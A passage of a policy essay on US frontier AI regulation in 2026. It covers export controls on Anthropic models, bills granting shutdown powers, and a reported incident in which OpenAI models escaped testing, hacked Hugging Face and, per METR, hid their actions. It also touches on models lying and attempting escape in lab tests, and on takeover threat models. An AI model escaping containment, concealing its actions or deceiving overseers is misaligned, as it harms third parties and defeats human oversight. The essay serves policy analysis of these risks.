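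Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon got Fable to reveal flaws in some software code. They told Anthropic. An independent cybersecurity expert thought the findings were minor, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised them on a call with administration officials, who took them much more seriously. The government reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models for all users. When Anthropic objected, Trump allowed the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to impose export controls. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that the company would have to take the model down, and Lutnick answered that this was the intention.

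Export controls normally restrict which foreigners can receive a technology. They could also take a model off the American market, probably because a company running an online service can't easily tell which users are foreign. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Like the TSA after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the administration could act at once without a new law. It used export controls, which Congress hadn't designed for judging whether a model is safe. The action was not based on a published standard, and Anthropic and the White House began discussing how to measure the severity of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) only after the models had been removed. Security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, urged the administration to restore Fable because they thought its removal hurt defenders more than attackers. The motive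 is also disputed. The White House was already annoyed that Anthropic had given a South Korean company access to Mythos, and Transformer could not rule out dislike of Anthropic as a motive.

OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. This was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products and had a strong reason to agree. The Lawfare analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about how its testing framework worked.

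### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The term fits in that the damage was limited, but the same failure could do much more harm with a more capable model or a more important target. The incident also fits the definition of a focusing event better than Mythos does, because the harm was sudden, had an identifiable victim and became public all at once. But the victim was a technology company, and no bereaved parents came to Washington as they had for the chatbot bills.

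OpenAI first responded by promising more, as the bargaining models would predict. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This second containment failure came two months after the first and was, by OpenAI's account, much less serious.

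OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the safeguards the company added. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers around it. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Staff must also write safety cases, and a model needs one review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release.

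These measures go further than most of what companies promised in 2023, and they address the failure that occurred. But stopping a model in 35 seconds helps only if someone notices the problem and gives the order, and in July the first public report came from the victim. OpenAI can also drop any of the measures, and SB 53 would bind it to them only while they were in its compliance framework.

### Two bills on one day

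Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members introduced two bills that would let the government shut down a dangerous model, though most of the text of one bill was already seven weeks old.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the current floor of state law "into a federal ceiling". More than 200 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject that provision. On 23 July the sponsors introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan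 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports five original cosponsors.

The bill would sort developers into three tiers, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains.

- A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer that also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an independent audit every year.
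- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safety continuously. Perhaps five companies are this large.

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license the verification organisations and write minimum requirements for frameworks. This goes beyond California and New York, where a company mostly sets its own requirements. But the verifiers would apply a loose test, asking whether a company has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on a plain reading the model would pass. Nobody could estimate the benefits or the expected loss well, so the verifier would have a lot of discretion.

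The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A company that ignored an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day.

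The second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to a different department, Homeland Security. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the department could order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", and that the sponsors, from both parties, cited the attack on Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the government could restrict a model or shut it down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supported the bill, argued that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" (Office of Rep. Lieu).

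Congress couldn't sensibly pass both bills as they stood. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the commerce secretary, but the Kill Switch Act would give much the same power to Homeland Security.

### How much of the FRONTIER Act answered July

Most of the FRONTIER Act was not a response to OpenAI's disclosure, despite the timing. The June draft already included safety frameworks, independent verifiers and incident reports. It also covered incidents that had caused no harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, whereas California counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Over the seven weeks after the June draft, the sponsors narrowed the override of state law and strengthened the audits. Daniel Parshall, who runs a small AI policy institute, wrote that it "wasn't a panic bill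 scribbled over a weekend", one of many reactions collected in *What They’re Saying* by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

The emergency orders are harder to date. The published June summary assigns CAISI to write voluntary standards, and outside readers treated the power to suspend a model as new in July. The file name of the sponsors' July summary is dated 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, and the bill text is stamped 22 July. The section on emergency orders probably took more than one night to draft, because it includes hearing rights, two kinds of order and a route for appeals.

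The events of June may explain it better. A commerce secretary had just removed two models without a written finding, a hearing or a time limit, all of which the FRONTIER Act would require. The act would also make its process the only route for removing a model, at least when the stated reason was an imminent catastrophe, so another administration could not use export controls instead. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment liked the bill's outside evaluations partly as an alternative to "exec branch scrambles".

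If the bill had been law in July, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to the Commerce Department, because a loss of control must be reported whether or not it does damage. The deadline would have been 72 hours, compared with 15 days in the June draft. An emergency order would have been less certain. The break-in presumably did far less than $1 billion of damage, so the secretary would have had to argue that the escape showed a larger disaster was imminent.

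The bill had no rule on how to contain a model during testing, though the need for one was the most direct lesson of the Hugging Face incident. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported on 24 August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add such language because of the incident and hoped the committee would take up the bill in September.

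Other proposals from that summer have different origins. A House bill that would make developers report dangerous capabilities, covered in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), dates from 25 June, a month before OpenAI's disclosure. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the act responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on controlling the speed of automated AI development.

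### The Senate talks and the election

The best chance of a law in 2026 came in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report of 14 September, says Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care would have been a bigger change than the FRONTIER Act, because a court or regulator could ask whether a company had been careful enough instead of checking whether it had followed its framework.

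The next day, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of their own (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But the midterm elections were seven weeks away, on 3 November, and no vote took place before them. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

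Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes congressional inaction to a lack of consensus and Trump's continued opposition to regulation. His opposition is consistent with the events of June if the administration wanted freedom to act, since a statute would have constrained the White House as well as the companies. It also made the bill a poor use of scarce time for Republican leaders, who would be asking their members to vote, just before an election, for something the president might veto.

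The override of state law was the other obvious problem. The same issue had helped to prevent a data security law after the Equifax breach, and it had already forced Obernolte and Trahan to rewrite their draft. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the FRONTIER Act, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to write its main rules, so an immediate override could leave a gap of at least six months.

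There were also too many bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of AI bills across the two chambers. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). A leading senator was still setting out principles with less than four weeks to go, so the two parties were probably not close to an agreed text.

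### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause, six AI companies signed a non-binding accord. The Senate talks had become public about two weeks earlier, and the threat of a law was probably as high as it had been all year. The bargaining models would predict a strong pledge at that moment. But the timing can't show that the companies meant the accord to head off a bill, and Trump's opposition was already doing much to block one.

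The most concrete demand is that frontier developers hire outside auditors. The White House's SI Force set a deadline of 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). State legislators had found outside audits the hardest promise to put into law, and both California and New York had dropped them.

Hiring an auditor is easy to verify, which makes it a better commitment than many of those from 2023. But it is only the first step, because a company can meet the deadline and still control what the auditor sees and publishes, and auditing methods are immature. Missing the deadline would not break any law, though a company might still hesitate to miss it because the same administration had withdrawn two of a competitor's models in June.

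### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine and described it as a version of proposals it had been making since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act in some ways. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

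But the draft would give the government less power than the FRONTIER Act in two ways. Evaluators would only have to register, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. The government would also have to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue the order first and defend it afterwards. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

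Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The events of June support that view, since the government removed Mythos and Fable within hours and without a judge. They also support Anthropic's side, because the evidence against Fable looked thin to an outside expert and nobody had to test it before the models were removed. A court hearing would protect well against a careless official but would be too slow for a model that was already spreading. The FRONTIER Act's combination of a short provisional order and a later hearing seems to handle both problems better.

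Both texts would have companies pay their own evaluators, the same arrangement Congress kept for financial auditors after Enron. Anthropic's draft requires only that the payment not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act would at least have the GAO report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the AI industry.

### Three bills in December

After the election, the proposals got tougher. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, three House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. On 3 December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act.

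Hashim and colleagues compare the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
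| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | Developer needs a licence for each advanced model | Government sets standards that models must meet |
| Power to block | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce secretary can block release |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act is the closest to what the administration had been doing informally since June, but it would give that process a legal basis. Unlike the other two, it would make a company wait for approval before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would allow the release unless the government found a reason to stop it. Under the MONITOR Act, any delay or staff shortage at the regulator would hold up every model, including safe ones.

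The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which is almost exactly what happened in the Hugging Face incident. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues point out that this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. No earlier bill had directly addressed such research.

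The bill's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, more than twice the time between the Mythos announcement and the publication of the draft. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not face the main duties until the middle of 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was faster, with a 180-day limit on the main rules, but it also required less of the regulator.

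In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter bill, which would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason criticised the bill for covering systems that already exist.

The most striking change is the loss of preemption. In June the main federal draft would have overridden state laws for three years. In July the FRONTIER Act would have overridden only new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, though this still would have affected SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law. By December none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. The change may please state legislators, but it also removes the main thing the bills offered industry and many Republicans. Obernolte, who sponsored the July bill, had not formally joined the revised one, although Trahan was still talking to him. The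 SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer.

All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless members pass them first, which is very unlikely. Democrats will control the next Congress, so the sponsors will have a friendlier audience when they reintroduce the bills, but the president will be the same.

### What came from the incident

The Hugging Face incident changed the arguments for regulation more than it changed the content of the bills.

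| Provision | First published | Connection to the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, outside verification and incident reports | June draft | Predates it |
| Reports of incidents that harmed nobody | June draft | Predates it, but would have covered it |
| Commerce Department's emergency orders | FRONTIER Act, July | Probably predates the disclosure |
| Homeland Security's power to shut down systems | AI Kill Switch Act, July | Sponsors cited it |
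| Rules on containing models under test | Subramanyam's proposal, August | Direct response |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions against others | SAFE AI Act, late 2026 | Close fit, but no proof of a link |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | SAFE AI Act, late 2026 | Closer to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement |

The table can't show how the incident affected people's willingness to support a bill. In June, Transformer wrote that Congress was unlikely to act before the elections. By September, two groups of senators wanted a vote. The break-in probably contributed to that change, along with Mythos, the export controls and the pace of AI progress, but one year is too short to separate their effects.

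### States and other governments

The states had acted earlier, mostly for other reasons. In their July summary, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors already listed the Illinois audit law among the statutes the act would affect. California's legislature had advanced two bills in June, SB 813 and AB 1405, to create a system of independent verification for AI. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. If the federal government does nothing more, the next escape may therefore fall under stricter state rules than the last one did, even if no state has passed a law in response to the last one.

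Abroad, the export controls had more immediate effects than the break-in. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France called it "a good thing" that the United States recognised AI's dangers but criticised the decision as "strictly nationalist" in some respects. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued that democratic countries must have access to the models, and the leaders reportedly discussed a "trusted access" scheme to guarantee that access. The governments that had lost access to a powerful model were therefore mainly worried about regaining it. The French company Mistral, whose customers can run its models themselves, reportedly saw a commercial opportunity.

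The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice already covered serious incidents and cybersecurity, so the EU didn't need a new law to respond to an incident like the one in July. But OpenAI disclosed the incident less than two weeks before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

Britain has no equivalent law. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter in December 2026. In a speech on 30 November, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, which are close to what AI companies promised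 in 2023 and 2024. Unless governments agree to more than principles, it will be another voluntary commitment, made by countries instead of companies.

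## What the record predicts for frontier AI commitments

Sixteen incidents, most of them famous because of the laws that followed, are too few to give exact odds for AI, but they support forecasts that later events can test. The percentages in the table are judgements based on those cases and adjusted for what happened in 2026.

In the table, a "serious incident" is one in which a frontier AI model breaks into another organisation's systems or contributes to serious physical or economic damage. It must also happen in the United States after 5 December 2026 and lead the national news. A "catastrophe" is a serious incident that also meets the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

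| Forecast | Confidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After the next serious incident, the company responsible announces new safeguards before any American authority issues an order or passes a law about it | 80% | An order or law comes first |
| After a catastrophe, federal officials issue a binding order against a developer within a month | 65% | No order within a month |
| After a catastrophe, Congress passes no frontier AI safety law within a year | 80% | A law within a year |
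| Congress passes one within two years of the catastrophe | 50% | No law after two years |
| Governments adopt no binding international agreement within two years of the catastrophe | 90% | They adopt one |
| The first federal frontier AI law requires published safety frameworks and incident reports | 85% | It omits either |
| That law requires someone outside the company to evaluate models | 75% | It leaves evaluation to the company |
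| That law lets the government halt a model | 75% | It contains no such power |
| That law neither limits the pace of AI development nor lets a regulator do so | 85% | It does either |
| If a law requires annual outside audits, lawmakers or officials narrow, delay or repeal the requirement within five years | 55% | It starts on time and stays intact |

An 80 percent forecast should fail one time in five, so a single miss would prove little. If most forecasts of 75 percent or more failed, AI would have departed from the pattern in other industries.

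### A pledge first, then perhaps an order

A company can announce a safeguard within hours, and Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI all announced safeguards before any American law or order dealt with their incidents. The main reason to doubt that companies will keep acting first is the Fable case of June 2026, in which the government forced Anthropic's model off the market and its order led the company to promise further action. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic strengthened the model's safeguards and agreed to help build a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

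After a catastrophe, officials would have a strong reason to act without waiting for Congress. But no federal law gives them an emergency power designed for AI models. They would have to stretch export controls or some other law again, and a court might stop them.

A statute would take longer. The outcome depended on Congress in nine of the 16 historical cases. Two of the nine (22 percent) led to a statute within about a year, and six (67 percent) did within two years. The two-year forecast for AI is lower than 67 percent because the nine cases overrepresent famous laws and because President Trump has opposed regulation.

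Something other than an accident could also prompt a law. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill in September 2026, and people familiar with the talks said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive. LaCasse relays this account from Semafor in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

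Even a quickly passed statute would be slow compared with the pace of AI development. The six historical statutes took a median of 19 months. If Congress then gave companies another 18 months to comply, as the SAFE AI Act mostly would, the duties would begin about three years after the incident. Three years before December 2026, Anthropic's first safety framework was less than three months old. Only three months separated the Mythos announcement from the break-in at Hugging Face. An agency with a text already drafted could act faster, but no federal agency clearly has the authority to impose one on frontier models.

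### What Congress would copy and what it would have to write

Promises to publish frameworks and report incidents are the easiest to turn into law because California, New York and the EU have already written the text, and the leading companies already comply with much of it. A requirement for outside audits is less certain because states have found one hard to pass and the December bills differ on who should do the testing.

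Advocates have already said what rules they want. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked senators for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They welcomed the companies' recent voluntary commitments to transparency but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

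Companies' existing promises are little help in drafting a power to halt a model, because a company that promises to pause still decides when to do so. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). California's vetoed SB 1047 had already proposed a shutdown duty in 2024. Even Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model, though only through a court.

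Limits on the pace of development have much less support. They would cost the leading companies more than any other measure, and there is no agreed way to measure that pace. Opponents can also argue that China would not slow down.

The government might instead hand the job to an industry body. Kahn and Forlini report from Bloomberg that in July 2026 the White House was reviewing a proposal for one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested something similar. Companies would join voluntarily at first, and membership would become compulsory once the body's safety assessments had proved reliable. The electricity industry followed roughly this path, but its first enforceable standards came 39 years after its voluntary council was founded. Without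 a deadline, companies could argue indefinitely that the assessments weren't yet reliable enough.

### Which provisions look exposed

A recurring cost and a late start made earlier rules vulnerable, and annual audits have both. Frameworks and incident reports cost less and are already in use. The bigger danger to the state versions is that Congress will override them, as the federal drafts of June and September would have done.

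A power to halt models would probably survive as long as nobody used it, because an unused power places little burden on companies. Its first use would create opponents, including customers. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) warned businesses that they could lose access to a model they relied on for critical work.

The arrangements that depend on the White House are the weakest. A president can end the voluntary reviews of new models, or ignore the audit deadline in the September accord, without asking Congress.

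### Whether a first disaster would leave a second chance

These forecasts all assume that AI will resemble the earlier industries in the record, every one of which survived its worst accident and could improve its rules afterwards. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people may not get that chance with AI. A warning shot is a smaller failure that alerts people to a larger danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligent system wouldn't attempt a takeover until it could succeed. Any smaller disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people might not connect it with superintelligence.

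The historical record can't show that waiting for a disaster before regulating is safe, because an accident that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it. If a first disaster had a 10 percent chance of being unrecoverable, a government that waited for it would fail at least one time in ten, however good the law it passed afterward.

Some AI safety researchers reply that visible failures are more likely than the early arguments assumed. Developers replace models often, so a model might act before it is ready. A model can also be excellent at hacking but poor at judging what it can get away with. The July break-in is consistent with this view, and it wasn't the only case. Agents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have hacked third parties in separate incidents, according to Common Dreams' *‘Urgency Is Real’*. These cases show that current systems fail where people can see them, but not that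 much more capable systems will.

Another reply is that politicians don't need a disaster if they understand that AI could kill them too. Governments took the atomic bomb seriously before anyone had detonated one, but they responded by building one, so this example supports the pessimists at least as well. California's SB 53 is a better example because it passed without a catastrophe, though it requires little of companies.

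Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could learn much from an accident. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers identified the probable cause as damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and changed the design. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out why it happened. Not knowing the cause seriously limits developers' ability to repair models, but it limits regulators less. The offshore regulator issued its 2010 rule before investigators knew why the Macondo well had blown out, and a regulator could require developers to contain models during tests without knowing why a model tried to leave.

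### Incidents that teach the wrong lesson

People may also misread a recoverable disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers would say that the danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build models that can defend against pandemics. They cite covid-19 as a precedent, because by August 2025 governments had done little to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though scientists could not rule out that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. People can also use a disaster to promote a plan they had before it. Officials who already wanted to remove Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks to argue for doing so, although Iraq had not carried them out.

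Within a day, four people quoted by Kahn and Forlini had drawn conflicting but defensible lessons from the July break-in. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack because leading American models had refused requests that looked too much like hacking. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted American policy to support open models that could compete with China's. Robert Trager of Oxford thought governments were more likely to restrict open models, and that they would then owe everyone else protection against cyberattacks. The security researcher Jake Williams suspected an ordinary failure of control in OpenAI's laboratory.

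Misuse was harder to blame because there was no human attacker. If a criminal had directed the models, Congress could have punished the criminal and left developers alone, as it left the makers of image apps alone in the Take It Down Act. A catastrophe caused by misuse may therefore quickly produce a law that does little to change how companies develop models.

Campaigners who oppose waiting for warning shots argue that an incident mostly persuades people who already know what it would mean. Suppose an AI agent caused deaths at several hospitals. Early reports might blame a power cut at one and a faulty software update at another, and much of the public would lose interest before anyone found the common cause. They conclude that explaining the risk has to come before an incident. They are probably right about the public, but the Senate talks suggest that a few well-informed legislators can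 act before most voters have a settled opinion.

### Rivalry between states

International agreements are harder still. They tend to follow a disaster only when several conditions are already in place.

- The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 led to two binding conventions, on early notification and on assistance, within five months. Fallout had crossed borders, its source was clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could draft a text that both sides in the Cold War would consider.
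- Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. They had been negotiating for years, and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell.
- Three Mile Island produced no treaty because the harm stayed in one country. Fukushima, a far worse accident in 2011, produced only a non-binding action plan.
- Countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement after covid-19. It has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States isn't part of it.

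AI currently lacks most of these advantages. It has no equivalent of the IAEA, people could dispute whether a model or its user caused the harm, and the leading countries are competing. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them stress that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead the field, and that nothing has created a consensus about AI's dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. They also warn that controls can seem unfair. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed to lock in the American lead. The export controls of June 2026 could raise the same suspicion.

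Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison, arguing that history can be useful without providing a model to copy. Governments can draw concepts from it, see what is likely to fail, and remember that leaders once seriously discussed ideas as radical as international ownership of dangerous technology. The same defence applies to comparisons with chemicals, oil and aviation. Voluntary safety programmes declined when regulation seemed unlikely, which is a useful warning even if an AI law modelled on the offshore rules turned out to be useless.

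Rivalry between countries is a weaker obstacle to domestic law than to treaties. The EU and several American states have regulated frontier AI despite competition with China, and the federal government was willing to take two leading American models off the market.

### Who would investigate

Hugging Face reported the July break-in to law enforcement, and several attorneys general took an interest. But Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out in The Guardian that no agency had both the authority and the expertise to investigate it. As far as they knew, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Early accounts described models trying to do well on a test, but METR, a research organisation and one of the outside examiners, described hundreds of coordinated agents that also took steps to hide what they were doing.

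Common Dreams reports that Arnold and Llerena want a federal body similar to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The new body could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it could open an investigation only after defined events, would have to limit the investigation to the incident, and would protect certain confidential information. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) asked Congress itself to investigate. DiMolfetta reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026) that in November, during a run of technology outages, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents.

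*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that the investigating agency should also be able to order all relevant developers to improve their security, based on the causes it finds. The NTSB has no such power. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB made 33 recommendations to the FAA. It judged the FAA's responses to 11 of them unacceptable (Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). One concerned a system that could have warned the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. Eighteen months after the crash, Congress was still deadlocked over competing safety measures (Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

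Investigators who can punish people may learn less from them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine industries and finds that few succeed both at learning from mistakes and at holding companies responsible. American aviation has the best-known system for learning. Pilots and others report problems to NASA, which has no power over them, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975.

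The railroads' copy of the system attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim think AI could have similar trouble. Developers compete fiercely, guard technical information, and have almost no unions like those that help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. In June 2024, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, probably at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The rail example suggests the hub might have received few reports from the companies that mattered most.

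Some evidence supports mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim cite research in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 percent on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies there didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in the states that closed this loophole.

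Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend starting with mandatory reports of a few clearly defined, severe events and voluntary reports of everything else. Otherwise, they warn, poor reports could overwhelm officials. This is sensible for most harms, but reporting an escaped model should be mandatory even if it does no damage. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events, so a rule that covers only harmful events would miss most of the warnings. Companies also have an obvious reason not to report an escape voluntarily.

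Reports are useful only if someone can understand them, and AI companies employ most of the experts. Gailmard and colleagues contrast the federal AI Safety Institute's (now CAISI) 2024 budget of $10 million with Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. An investigator could borrow experts, as the NTSB does, but it would need enough of its own staff to recognise a misleading answer.

### Preparing for the next incident without fixing the wrong rule

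The easiest way to prepare is to agree in advance which events will trigger which responses. This settles part of the argument before an incident happens. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when models lied to their creators and tried to escape in laboratory tests, the response was "a collective shrug", although people had once assumed that the world would react to either. A law could, for example, require an outside investigation whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission, and a pause if it also hid what it was doing. Responses need to differ because incidents vary in severity, as OpenAI's second containment failure was much less serious than its first. Someone outside the company also has to enforce the trigger, because a company can drop one it sets for itself, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

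Lawmakers can pass a law sooner after an incident if a draft already exists, but the draft reflects what worried people before the incident. Romano made this criticism of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Drafters can reduce the problem by checking whether a bill would have prevented, or at least revealed, real incidents.

A law that follows the latest incident too closely has the opposite fault. After July, Congress could easily have banned live internet access during tests, which would have dealt with one escape route but not with the models a company's staff use in their daily work. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told Fortune that most existing rules don't cover such internal use.

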